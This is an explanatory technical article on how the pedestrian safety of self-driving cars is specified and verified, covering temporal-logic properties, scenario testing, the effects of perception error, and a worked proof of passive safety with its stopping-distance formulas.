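# Verifying the safety of self-driving cars around pedestrians: formal proof, scenario testing and perception error

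## How a self-driving car works and what counts as evidence of its safety

A self-driving car can steer, accelerate and brake through a whole trip with no human driver. Engineers and regulators call the equipment that does the driving an automated driving system. *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a notice from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, defines it as hardware and software that together can perform the entire task of driving on a sustained basis. Such cars already carry paying passengers. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had passed 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

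Pedestrians are hard for self-driving cars to protect because they have nothing to shield them in a collision and can change direction within a single step, sometimes from behind a parked van. A developer has to give other people good reason to believe that a driverless car will not endanger pedestrians, and has to do so before anyone is injured. To judge those reasons, readers need to know roughly what happens inside the car between a person nearing the kerb and the brakes engaging.

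### From the sensors to the brakes

According to SEMA News, a US car-parts trade bulletin, NHTSA divides a self-driving car's work into four functions: sensing, perception, planning and control. Many engineers add a fifth, prediction, between perception and planning. For example, a car might approach a crossing at 11 m/s (about 40 km/h, or 25 mph) while a woman walks towards the road from the right. The figures that follow are invented but realistic.

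A self-driving car's sensors produce raw measurements, in which nothing is yet labelled as a pedestrian. Cameras record grids of coloured pixels. Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points, and radar measures distances and speeds. Waymo uses all three because their strengths differ. Lidar gives precise geometry, cameras can read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar still works in heavy rain, fog or dust.

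Perception turns the measurements into a description of the street, mostly using neural networks trained on large sets of labelled examples. For the woman at the crossing, the description might be "pedestrian, 22 m ahead, 2.1 m to the right of the car's path, walking towards it at 1.4 m/s". Prediction adds what she may do next. If she keeps walking, she will enter the car's path in 1.5 seconds and leave it about 1.4 seconds later, but she may also stop at the kerb. Planning then checks possible movements of the car against both possibilities. At a steady 11 m/s, the car would reach the crossing after 2 seconds, while the woman was in its path, so the planner selects a trajectory that brakes. If the brakes take half a second to act and then slow the car by 5 m/s every second, it travels 5.5 m before braking and 12.1 m during it, and stops 4.4 m before the crossing. Control converts this trajectory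 into brake pressure and steering angle, and corrects for slopes or a slippery surface. The cycle repeats many times a second.

Each stage after sensing uses only the previous stage's output. Suppose the woman is really 16 m away but perception places her at 22 m. The planner's arithmetic is still correct and the car brakes as planned, but it hits her at 4 m/s unless a later cycle corrects the error. Braking harder, at 8 m/s², would have stopped the car in just over 13 m, but a distance of 22 m did not require it. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) uses *s* for the true state of the world and *s*-est for the state that perception estimates. A guarantee about how the car responds to *s*-est protects the woman only to the extent that *s*-est agrees with *s*.

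The car industry's older safety methods do not settle whether a self-driving car is safe, partly because the car can do harm even when no component has broken. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) point out in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* that the standard ISO 26262 deals with known component failures. A newer standard, ISO 21448, addresses cars that do harm while everything in them works as designed.

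Some newer systems do not clearly separate these stages. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, as Axios reported in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Such a network may never output a distance such as "22 m" that a tester could check against a measurement, and *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) attributes the difficulty of locating errors in these systems to the lack of such intermediate outputs. However, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many end-to-end systems keep some internal structure. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained end to end but still outputs explicit objects, partly so that software can check them.

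### Where the car may drive

Developers try to show that a car is safe within its operational design domain, the set of conditions they designed it to drive in, rather than everywhere. The standard definition comes from the engineering body SAE, and BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) adds that the limits may concern weather, geography, time of day, or the presence or absence of certain kinds of road and traffic. Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples. One system drives only in slow traffic on well-kept, controlled-access freeways in fair weather. The other drives only inside a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

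These limits reduce what the developer has to show in a safety argument. The car at the crossing was travelling at about 25 mph and needed 17.6 m to stop. At twice the speed, with the same delay and the same brakes, it would need more than 59 m, so it would have to detect the woman from more than three times as far away. A speed cap therefore limits how far ahead the car must be able to see, and a daylight rule means the developer doesn't have to account for the dark coat on an unlit road.

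In return, the University of York's *Defining the operating environment* requires the developer to show that the vehicle is safe within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing over to a human driver or by reducing the risk to a minimum on its own. If the developer cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough inside the domain, the domain should be made smaller. A map edge is easy to detect, but rain is much harder because it thickens gradually and degrades the sensors that have to detect it.

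### Proof and test

Formal verification is mathematical proof that every behaviour of a model satisfies a property. The model is a mathematical description of the car, the pedestrian and the road. The property is a precise statement that must hold in every run of the system, such as "the car never touches a pedestrian while it is moving". Assumptions are statements about the car, the pedestrian and the road that are accepted without proof.

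A very small example contains all of these. A car travels at speed *v* towards a person who stands still at distance *d*. After a delay *ρ* it brakes with deceleration *b*. During the delay it covers *vρ*, and while braking it covers *v*²/(2*b*), so it stops short of the person whenever

*d* > *vρ* + *v*²/(2*b*).

The assumptions are that the delay never exceeds *ρ*, that the brakes always deliver at least *b*, and that the person does not walk towards the car. Under these assumptions, the conclusion holds for every combination of speed, delay, braking strength and distance that satisfies the inequality. This covers infinitely many cases without any test drives. A test drive at 11 m/s towards a dummy 22 m away would check only one of them.

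Researchers have done the same for much richer models, using a computer program to check each step. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2017) proves safety properties for robots that steer along curves among moving obstacles, with imperfect sensors and actuators. The proofs represent the robot's top speed as a symbol, so they cover all top speeds at once, whereas a test has to fix a value such as 2 m/s. The paper notes that a proof can show that no faults remain in the model, which testing and simulation cannot do, but that it cannot show that the model is realistic. For example, a proof cannot establish that the brakes deliver 5 m/s² on wet leaves.

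Simulation runs the real driving software, or parts of it, in a virtual street. It is cheap, and it lets engineers test the software on a child running into the road ten thousand times without endangering anyone. Waymo prefers simulations in which the other road users react to the car, since traffic in a replayed recording carries on regardless of what the car does. But a simulator is itself a model of the street, and one that is accurate for one version of the software may not be accurate for the next. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, gives the example of a simulator that predicts one version's accident rate almost perfectly. The developer then installs a new version which, once in a hundred million times, makes an odd movement that confuses human drivers and leads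 to a crash. The simulator may not reproduce that confusion, because the old version never caused it. This is a strong argument against relying on a simulator to establish a tiny accident rate. It is a much weaker objection to using one to find faults, since engineers can investigate a virtual collision whether or not its frequency is right.

Track tests use a real car with real sensors and brakes, and the pedestrian is usually a dummy on a moving platform. Engineers can measure the values that a proof assumes, such as the delay before braking and the deceleration on a wet surface. However, track testing is limited to a modest number of runs and to situations that someone thought to stage.

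Public roads are the only place where a self-driving car meets people whose behaviour nobody has scripted. Waymo maintains that nothing can replace miles driven with no human in the car, because a car that is solely responsible meets situations that a simulation might leave out or a supervising driver might prevent. Waymo has an interest in saying this because it has driven so many of those miles, but the point is sound, since a supervisor who brakes early also prevents anyone from seeing what the car would have done. Zhao and colleagues call road testing, in a certain sense, the only way to validate a car, but they note that it is expensive, seldom produces a near-collision, and adds little when the car repeats familiar miles on quiet roads. They rate formal methods best on coverage and worst on the realism of the model, road driving the reverse, and simulation in the middle on both. These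 ratings are the judgement of four engineers, not measurements, though a different order would be hard to defend. Zhao and colleagues add that neither simulated nor real tests can cover every situation in even a small operational design domain.

Regulators have so far leaned towards tests. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers must support their claims through simulation, track testing and real-world trials, but does not list mathematical proof. The legal process is unfinished, because the draft regulation that reached the Secretary-General on 28 July counts as adopted only after a six-month period for objections (United Nations, 2026).

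### "Never, if" and "at most once in"

Guarantees about a car come in two forms, and they are easy to confuse because both can sound like "it is safe".

A worst-case guarantee rules out an event as long as certain conditions hold. For example, a car might be guaranteed never to touch a pedestrian while moving if nobody on foot exceeds 3 m/s, the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² of deceleration, and perception is never wrong by more than a metre. The guarantee applies to every combination of events that meets these conditions, however unlucky, but no longer applies if any of them fails.

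A probabilistic guarantee limits how often failures occur without ruling them out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate for human drivers at roughly one fatal accident per million hours of driving and suggest that society will want machines to be a thousand times better, at one per billion hours. They took that target from airbags and from aviation, where it is about the chance per hour that a wing falls off. The guarantee also depends on the mix of driving conditions, so a rate that holds for the streets, hours and weather of one city may not hold for another.

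Mitra and colleagues sort the methods in their survey partly by whether they address if a failure will ever happen or how probable it is. For an aircraft on a taxiway, the first question is whether it will ever leave the tarmac, and the second is how likely it is to do so. The second question is often more natural for a system that relies on a neural network, because nobody can promise that the network will be right every time.

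A sound safety argument for a real car will probably need both forms of statement. If the worst-case statement above has been proved, and its conditions fail at most once in 10,000 hours, then the forbidden collision also happens at most once in 10,000 hours, because it cannot happen while the conditions hold. The true rate may be far lower, since many failures will end harmlessly, but the proof alone can't show that. If perception misjudges a pedestrian's position by more than a metre once a week, a braking proof that assumes smaller errors gives little assurance of safety on the street, even if the proof is correct.

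### Why no car can promise zero collisions

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time, and they show that no car can keep to such actions. Their example is a car on a multi-lane road with other cars in front, behind and on both sides. It cannot stop one of them from driving into it, and it has no room to escape. Such positions arise on any highway with more than two lanes, so a car forbidden to enter them would have to stay parked. They therefore propose Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident and that it makes up for the reasonable mistakes of others. Mitsch and colleagues describe the same problem with a robot that has stopped in a corner, where somebody may still run into it.

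The difficulty is more acute with pedestrians, because the car is usually the one that does the harm. If a person steps out 5 m ahead of the car in the earlier example, the car covers 5.5 m before its brakes act. A lower speed beforehand could save that person, but better software cannot once they have stepped out. By the formula above, a car that must be able to stop within 5 m can travel at no more than 5 m/s, or 18 km/h. If people might step out a single metre ahead, the car would have to pass every occupied pavement at about 1.5 m/s, which is walking pace. Any useful guarantee therefore has to assume something about what pedestrians will and will not do, and each assumption that lets the car go faster also leaves some people outside the guarantee.

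## Stating a pedestrian-safety property precisely

The property "the car does not accelerate toward pedestrians" can be proved or tested only after someone defines "accelerate" and "toward" in quantities that a computer can compare. Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues note in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles* that there is no commonly accepted formal definition of safe driving. The developer therefore has to choose a property, and that choice determines which pedestrians a later proof will cover.

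### From a sentence to a formula

The rule uses three quantities. The distance *d* is the gap between the car and the pedestrian. The closing speed *c* is the rate at which that gap shrinks, so it is positive when they are getting closer. The commanded acceleration *a* is the value the planner sends to the motor and brakes, and it is negative for braking.

Temporal logic formulas join simple statements with ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or"), ¬ ("not") and → ("if … then"), and use operators to specify when those statements hold during a drive. G means "at every moment from now on", F means "now or at some later moment", X means "at the next step", and *p* U *q* means that *p* holds until *q* does. *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, a review by Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, gives the example G(*on road* → (*slow down* U *on pavement*)), which means that whenever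 a pedestrian is on the road, the car slows down until the pedestrian reaches the pavement.

In this notation, the rule about acceleration becomes

G(*c* > 0 → *a* ≤ 0),

and it has to hold for each pedestrian separately. A program can now read the record of a drive and return true or false.

The formula can be true even when the car hits a pedestrian. If a car holds 15 m/s with a person standing 20 m ahead, its acceleration is zero throughout, so the formula is true at every moment, but the car reaches the person in 1.3 seconds. A car that steers toward someone at constant speed also satisfies the formula.

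The formula also forbids things that careful drivers do. Suppose the car has stopped at a crossing and everyone has crossed, but one woman is still standing on the far kerb. The formula allows the car to start accelerating, because the closing speed is zero while it is stationary. But as soon as the car rolls forward, the gap shrinks while the acceleration is still positive, which makes the formula false, so the car cannot leave until she walks away. The formula would also prevent the car from speeding up on a long straight road if somebody were walking 300 m ahead. Both faults arise because the formula does not include *d*.

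### Leaving room to stop

A better rule asks whether the car could still stop after doing what it is about to do. The controller that Mitsch and colleagues verified has three options at each decision. It may always brake fully, it may stay where it is if it has already stopped, and it may drive on only if a distance condition holds. As a property of every decision, this reads

G(*full braking* ∨ *standing still* ∨ *d* > *D*),

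where *D* is the room the car needs. For a steady speed *v* and a person standing still, that was *vρ* + *v*²/(2*b*), with delay *ρ* and braking rate *b*. Now the car may also choose an acceleration *a* that it cannot revise for the time *ρ*, which adds *aρ*²/2 to the distance and means that it brakes from speed *v* + *aρ*. Until it stops, a pedestrian with top speed *V* may be coming straight at it. Together this gives

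*D* = *vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) + *V*(*ρ* + (*v* + *aρ*)/*b*).

This rearranges the condition in Mitsch and colleagues for choices that do not stop the car within the time *ρ*.

The condition has to cover holding speed as well as speeding up. If it applied only to speeding up, a car holding 15 m/s could hit the person ahead without breaking the rule. With *ρ* = 0.5 s, *b* = 5 m/s² and a person who stands still, *D* is 30 m at a steady 15 m/s, so the car must start braking well before the gap shrinks to 20 m. The car at the crossing can now go. If it pulls away at 2 m/s² and pedestrians can run at 3 m/s, it needs 2.45 m of room, and the woman on the far kerb is further away than that. But if it passes 5 m from her, it can hold only about 2.5 m/s, because the rule allows for her running at the car.

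Full braking must always be available, or the car could reach a position in which every action breaks the rule. Full braking is also enough to obey the rule, because the previous decision left room for it. This is the core of the proof of passive safety in the next section.

A car that never moves satisfies the repaired rule, so properties that rule out bad events need to be paired with one that requires progress. *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) combines the two for a crossing: G(*p* → ¬*c*) ∧ F *t*, where *p* now means that a pedestrian is on the crossing, *c* that the car is on it, and *t* that the car has reached its target. The paper's planner can violate the formula, because it assigns a penalty of 8 to hitting the pedestrian and accepts risk up to a threshold. In simulation, the car stopped closer to the crossing as the threshold rose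 from 0.1 to 5, and at a threshold of 10 it drove into the pedestrian. The formula was the same in every run, so a reader of a safety argument has to check both what the property is and how strictly the software enforces it.

Progress also depends on other people. To prove that their robot gets across an intersection, Mitsch and colleagues had to assume that the obstacle keeps moving at some minimum speed. This assumption may not hold for a pedestrian, who can stand on a crossing indefinitely.

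### What each notion of safety asks of pedestrians

The car uses the repaired rule to choose actions that meet a goal, and researchers have defined several goals that they all call safety. The table lists four from Mitsch and colleagues, in the symbols used above. The last column gives the room a car needs before it may accelerate at 2 m/s² from 11 m/s, assuming the same brakes and delay as before and pedestrians who can run at 3 m/s.

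| Notion | What must hold at every moment | What it assumes about pedestrians | Room needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | *d* > 0 | They never move | 20 m |
| Passive safety | *v* ≠ 0 → *d* > 0 | They never exceed speed *V* | 29 m |
| Passive friendly safety | *v* ≠ 0 → *d* > *V*²/(2*b*ₚ) + *τV* | They never exceed *V*, react within *τ* and can slow down at rate *b*ₚ | 33 m (*τ* = 1 s, *b*ₚ = 3 m/s²) |
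| Passive orientation safety | *v* ≠ 0 → (*d* > 0 ∨ (*hidden* ∧ *β* < *γ*)) | They never exceed *V*, and those out of view keep out of the car's way | 29 m to anyone in view, and 20 m of visible path |

Static safety forbids every contact, but it holds only among people who stand still, which makes it a property for bollards and parked vans.

Passive safety forbids contact while the car is moving, so the property still holds if a jogger runs into a stationary car. It assumes only a maximum speed for pedestrians. In the example, the car needs 2.9 seconds to stop, so each extra metre per second in that maximum adds 2.9 m to the distance required. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) lets a simulated pedestrian reach 3.5 m/s, but a child sprinting after a ball can run faster. The formula also shows a gap in passive safety,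 which allows the car to stop a centimetre from a pedestrian.

Passive friendly safety requires the car to leave enough room for the other party to stop as well. This helps a lot when the other party is a lorry, but a pedestrian can usually stop within a step or two, and the extra room helps her only if she has noticed the car. If she does not use that room and is hit, Mitsch and colleagues hold her responsible for the collision.

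Under passive orientation safety, the car is not at fault for contact with somebody it could not see when it chose its path, provided that it stayed within the area it could see. In the formula, *γ* is the angular width of that area and *β* is the angle through which the car has turned since it chose the path. Mitsch and colleagues introduced this property because passive safety requires a robot to stop for an obstacle close behind it, even when driving on would increase the gap. They add that stopping may be right among walking pedestrians but is unhelpful in traffic lanes. The exception for unseen people also covers a child who runs out from behind a parked van, so a developer who uses this property for a city street needs a separate safety argument for people who are out of sight.

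"Never at fault" is the most misleading of the names because it covers two different properties. *REFINE* (2022), a method for planning a car's path, defines a car as not at fault if it has stopped or is never in collision while it moves, which is passive safety. In the RSS rules of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, fault depends on who has priority. On a typical residential street the pedestrian has priority, and the car must be cautious. But if a pedestrian is waiting at a zebra crossing with a red light while the car has a green one, the car may assume that she will stay on the pavement and may drive at normal speed. If she steps out when the car is too close to stop and it hits her, the car is not responsible under RSS, even though the collision violates passive safety. A claim that a car is "provably never at fault" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

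For pedestrians, passive safety with a high assumed maximum walking or running speed *V* is the better starting point, because it requires the least of people who never agreed to follow its assumptions. The drawback is that the car must crawl past a pedestrian on the kerb. If a developer makes further assumptions to avoid this, the property should state them so that others can see them.

### A pedestrian who is detected and a pedestrian who is there

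The rule "if a pedestrian is detected, do not accelerate" depends on what the car's software reports. If perception misses a man in a dark coat, the "if" part is false, so the car satisfies the rule even if it speeds up and hits him. A car whose detector never reported anyone would always satisfy it. The rule "if a pedestrian is there, do not accelerate" depends instead on who is actually present, so it correctly classifies speeding up in front of the man as a violation, even though the car did not detect him.

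Rules about actual pedestrians and rules about detected pedestrians are easy to confuse because formulas often contain just the word "pedestrian". *RepV* (2025), which checks robots' plans against rules, includes the rule "G pedestrian → X ¬ publish velocity", meaning that whenever a pedestrian is present, the robot must not send a command to move at the next step. The paper ties words such as "stop sign" to the outputs of observation software, so this rule is about what the robot has detected.

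Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, keep the two apart. Their top-level property is about the world: there are no impacts with pedestrians, or G ¬*collision*. They then use one symbol for the pedestrian's true position along the road, *x*ₚ, and another for the estimated position, *x̂*ₚ, and state what has to connect them:

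(*x*ₚ ≤ *range* → *x̂*ₚ − *x*ₚ ≤ *ε*) ∧ (*x*ₚ ≥ *x* → *x̂*ₚ ≥ *x*).

Within sensor range, perception may place the pedestrian at most *ε* further along the road than she is. If she is ahead of the car's position *x*, perception must not place her behind it. The first requirement limits errors in only one direction, because a pedestrian who seems nearer than she is merely makes the car brake early. A proof that uses this formula applies to the real street provided that perception meets both requirements. If perception misses a pedestrian, there is no estimated position *x̂*ₚ to compare with her true position, so the requirements are not met.

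A specification for the detector itself is hard to write. To state that the car has detected every pedestrian in an image, *CAMUS* (2019) explains, one must know whether the image contains pedestrians and where they are, and anyone who could extract that without mistakes would already have solved the problem. Definitions in words do not help much either. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers defining a pedestrian by legs, torso, arms and head, and points out that each of these is as hard to specify as "pedestrian". *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) recommends specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead, as "no impacts with pedestrians" does.

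A rule about the world is harder to check than a rule about the software. A car's own log contains everything needed to test the software rule, but it doesn't identify pedestrians whom the perception system missed. To test the rule about the world, engineers need a separate record of where pedestrians actually were, which can come from a simulator, instruments on a test track, or people who label the recordings.

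### A margin in metres

A true-or-false verdict treats a car that passed a pedestrian at 3 m the same as one that passed at 10 m. Signal temporal logic (STL), a form of temporal logic for measured quantities and real time limits, also gives a number, called robustness, for how well a drive satisfied the formula. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) sets out the rules for calculating it. The robustness of a simple comparison is the amount by which it holds. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. G takes the smallest value over time, and F takes the largest. The drive satisfied the formula if the result is positive and violated it if the result is negative.

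*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) used the property G(*dist* > 2.5 m) for a car turning right past a pedestrian who hesitates while crossing. If the distances in one run are 9.0, 5.1, 3.2 and 4.4 m, the margin is the smallest distance minus 2.5 m, which is 0.7 m. If the car came within 1.9 m in another run, the margin would be −0.6 m. Test engineers can have a program search for scenarios that lower the margin, which is far quicker than waiting for a failure.

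The margin is useful only if the formula is well chosen. In the original rule, G(*c* > 0 → *a* ≤ 0), "if … then" means "not the first, or the second", so the margin at each moment is the larger of −*c* and −*a*. For the car that holds 15 m/s toward a person, the margin is exactly 0 until the impact. Conventions differ on whether 0 passes. *μDrive* (2024) counts it as a violation, while *ScenicRules* (2026) builds its formulas from comparisons that are true at 0. If the same car brakes at only 0.5 m/s², its margin rises to 0.5, a clear pass, but it still hits the person at 14.3 m/s. The calculation also compares a speed with an acceleration as though they had the same units, so designers who mix quantities in one formula need to scale them first.

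Since G keeps only the worst moment, a brief close pass and a long one can get the same score. The score can also miss differences in timing. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) distinguishes this margin in space from a margin in time, which measures how much delay or advance a drive could tolerate. The margin in time may be more useful when a pedestrian might step out a fifth of a second sooner.

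### Traffic rules as formulas

Traffic law already contains many properties that protect pedestrians, but they are worded for human readers. Rizaldi (2019), in *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, quotes the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires a driver to keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle in front, and the German overtaking rule, which requires "sufficient side clearance", especially to pedestrians and cyclists. Neither phrase contains a number. Rizaldi first writes German overtaking rules in temporal logic, leaving the basic terms undefined. He then defines those terms using lane geometry and a safe distance that he has proved correct with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. He criticises an earlier verification project for assuming without proof that 5 m was a safe distance.

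Mehdipour and colleagues report that many formalised rules have the form G(*premise* → *conclusion*), which they found in work on German rules for dual carriageways. Most of the proofs they review concern following another vehicle or keeping and changing lanes, partly because a suitable model of everything else on the road is hard to find. Some proofs also rely on cooperation. *Specifying Safety of Autonomous Vehicles in Signal Temporal Logic* (Arechiga, 2019) presents contracts that prevent collisions if all traffic participants follow them, which is reasonable to expect of other software but not of a four-year-old.

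Rules also conflict. A car that crosses a lane marking to give a pedestrian more room does the right thing but violates a formula that requires every rule to hold. Mehdipour and colleagues describe ranking the rules by priority as a remedy, for example putting clearance to pedestrians above staying in lane, and staying in lane above the speed limit. Under one test based on such a ranking, a car's path fails only if another path would have broken only lower-priority rules.

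Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Ethics* that temporal logic is poorly suited to stating duties. In temporal logic, "always *p*" (written G *p*) implies that *p* is true now, but a car that ought to give way sometimes doesn't. If G *p* stands for the duty, it contradicts the fact that the car has broken it. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the formula cannot be used to work out what a car already blocking the crossing ought to do next. The paper uses a logic of obligation instead. "Always" is still the right word for a proof that a collision never happens, but the objection applies when developers use the same formulas to describe legal duties.

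Legal duties also vary with the situation and the jurisdiction, as *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) stresses. That paper uses large language models to derive requirements from legal texts, and automated translation makes it more important that someone reads the result closely. The pedestrian rule in *RepV* is written without brackets. It is evidently meant as G(*pedestrian* → X ¬*publish velocity*), which applies whenever a pedestrian is present. By the usual convention, however, G applies only to *pedestrian*, so the rule restrains the robot only if a pedestrian is present at every step.

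## Proving the property for a model of the car's motion

Passive safety, the property that the car is at rest whenever it touches a pedestrian, is simple enough to prove completely. Mitsch and colleagues proved it for wheeled robots with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover (a program that builds a proof from a fixed set of logical rules and checks every step). Their examples are slow indoor robots, but the theorem also applies to the speed and brakes of a car, as long as the car moves as the model describes.

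### Decisions and motion in one model

A car under computer control is a hybrid system because it combines decisions at separate moments with continuous motion. The software might choose an acceleration five times a second, and the car and the pedestrian keep moving between choices. At 10 m/s, the car travels 2 m in that time, so a proof has to cover both the software's choices and the motion between them.

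Differential dynamic logic is a notation for programs of this kind and for statements about them. The table lists the constructs used in the proof. Here α and β stand for programs, and *F*, *Q* and *φ* stand for conditions.

| Construct | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *x* := *e* | Set *x* to the value *e* | The car sets its acceleration to full braking |
| *x* := ∗ | Set *x* to any number at all | The pedestrian picks a velocity |
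| ?*F* | Continue if *F* holds, otherwise discard this run | Keep only velocities up to a limit |
| α; β | Do α, then β | Decide, then move |
| α ∪ β | Do either α or β | Brake or accelerate |
| α∗ | Repeat α any number of times | A drive of any length |
| {*x*′ = *e* & *Q*} | Let *x* change at the rate *e* for any length of time while *Q* holds | The car's position changes at the rate of its speed |
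| [α]*φ* | *φ* holds after every possible run of α | The car never hits anyone while moving |
| ⟨α⟩*φ* | *φ* holds after at least one run of α | The car can reach the far side of a junction |

On a straight road with one pedestrian ahead, a single cycle of the model comes down to three lines:

*v* := ∗; ?(−*V* ≤ *v* ≤ *V*)

*a* := −*b* ∪ (?*s* = 0; *a* := 0) ∪ (?*safe*; *a* := *A*)

*t* := 0; {*p*′ = *s*, *s*′ = *a*, *o*′ = *v*, *t*′ = 1 & *s* ≥ 0 ∧ *t* ≤ *ε*}

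In the first line, the pedestrian picks any velocity *v*, towards the car or away from it, up to a top speed *V*. In the second, the car sets its acceleration *a* using one of the three options from the previous section: braking at its full rate *b*, staying put if its speed *s* is zero, or accelerating at its maximum rate *A* if the test *safe* holds. In the third, the car's position *p* and the pedestrian's position *o* change for at most *ε* seconds, the longest time the car can take to react, including delays in its sensors and brakes. (*s* and *ε* replace the *v* and *ρ* of the earlier formulas.) The condition *s* ≥ 0 prevents braking from moving the car backwards.

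The second line lists the actions a planner may take but doesn't specify how it chooses among them, so the theorem covers every planner that takes only those actions. The model also leaves the pedestrian's choices open, and the pedestrian can reverse direction instantly. In one extension, Mitsch and colleagues let obstacles change velocity any number of times between two of the car's decisions, and the proof still holds.

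The theorem states that if the car starts at rest and clear of the pedestrian, then

[*cycle*∗](*s* ≠ 0 → *distance* > 0).

Statements of this form concern only the state in which a run ends. A car could therefore pass through a pedestrian in the middle of a run without making the statement false, as Selvaraj (2022) points out in *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods*, a doctoral thesis from the Swedish driving-software company Zenseact. The model above avoids this problem because the motion in the third line may end at any moment up to *ε*, so every moment of the drive is the end of some run.

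In the full model, the robot moves in two dimensions and steers along arcs. Its test measures distance as the larger of the separations along two fixed axes. If those axes run along and across the road, a person 14 m ahead and 14 m to the side counts as 14 m away, although the straight-line distance is 19.8 m. This simplifies the arithmetic but makes the car more cautious than it has to be.

### How much room the car needs

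The test *safe* decides when the car may accelerate. It requires

*distance* > *s*²/(2*b*) + *Vs*/*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*Aε*²/2 + *ε*(*s* + *V*)).

This is the room *D* from the repaired rule, with the car's maximum acceleration in place of its chosen acceleration. The formula covers the worst case, in which the car accelerates for the full reaction time and then brakes to a stop while the pedestrian runs straight at it.

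Without any delay, the car would need *s*/*b* seconds to stop and would cover *s*²/(2*b*) in that time, while the pedestrian covered *Vs*/*b*. These are the first two terms. During the delay, the car covers *εs* + *Aε*²/2 and the pedestrian covers *εV*, which together make up the last bracket. The delay also leaves the car faster by *Aε*, so braking takes *Aε*/*b* seconds longer. The extra braking distance is

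(*s* + *Aε*)²/(2*b*) − *s*²/(2*b*) = (*A*/*b*)(*εs* + *Aε*²/2),

and in the extra time the pedestrian covers another (*A*/*b*)*εV*. Both are *A*/*b* times the corresponding distances during the delay, which is why the factor in front of the bracket is *A*/*b* + 1.

The next table shows this calculation for a car that is moving at 10 m/s (36 km/h), brakes at 6 m/s², accelerates at 2 m/s² and reacts within 0.2 seconds.

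| Part of the formula | Pedestrian limited to 2 m/s | Pedestrian limited to 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Car brakes from its present speed | 8.33 m | 8.33 m |
| Pedestrian moves during that braking | 3.33 m | 8.33 m |
| Both move during the delay | 2.44 m | 3.04 m |
| Both move during the extra braking | 0.81 m | 1.01 m |
| Total | 14.9 m | 20.7 m |

For somebody who can run at 5 m/s, nearly half of the 20.7 m is room for the runner.

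The delay terms are easy to forget. The dynamic window algorithm, a 1997 method on which Mitsch and colleagues modelled their controller, allows any speed from which the robot can brake before it reaches an obstacle, but it ignores reaction time. It would let a car travel at 10 m/s with a lamp post 8.4 m ahead. If the car then held its speed for 0.2 seconds before braking, it would hit the post at 4.8 m/s. An attempt to prove the rule safe in a model with delays fails, and the engineer can see from the failure that a term is missing.

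### Why the guarantee lasts for the whole drive

The test concerns one decision, but a drive contains an unlimited number of them. To cover them all, the proof uses a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no cycle can break. Here the invariant is

*s* ≠ 0 → *distance* > *s*²/(2*b*) + *Vs*/*b*.

In words, the invariant is that a moving car could brake to a stop right now without touching the pedestrian. It holds at the start because the car is at rest. It also implies passive safety, since the room on the right-hand side is positive whenever the car is moving. The remaining step is to show that each of the car's three options preserves the invariant.

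If the car brakes for *t* seconds, it covers *st* − *bt*²/2 and the pedestrian covers at most *Vt*, so the gap shrinks by at most *st* − *bt*²/2 + *Vt*. The car's speed falls to *s* − *bt*, and putting this speed into the invariant shows that the room needed falls by exactly the same amount. The gap was larger than the room needed before braking, so it is still larger afterwards.

If the car stays at rest, the "if" part of the invariant is false, so there is nothing to check. If the car accelerates, it has already passed the test, which requires enough room for the delay and for braking from the higher speed. A cycle shorter than *ε* uses less of that room.

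Suppose a pedestrian 15 m away walks towards the car at 2 m/s. The car may accelerate because the gap is just over the required 14.92 m. After 0.2 seconds it is travelling at 10.4 m/s and the gap is 12.56 m, of which it needs 12.48 m to stop in time. Accelerating again would require a gap of 15.8 m, so the car has to brake. After one cycle of braking, its speed is 9.2 m/s and the gap is 10.20 m, of which it needs 10.12 m. The gap remains 8 cm longer than needed through every later cycle, and the car stops 8 cm from the pedestrian.

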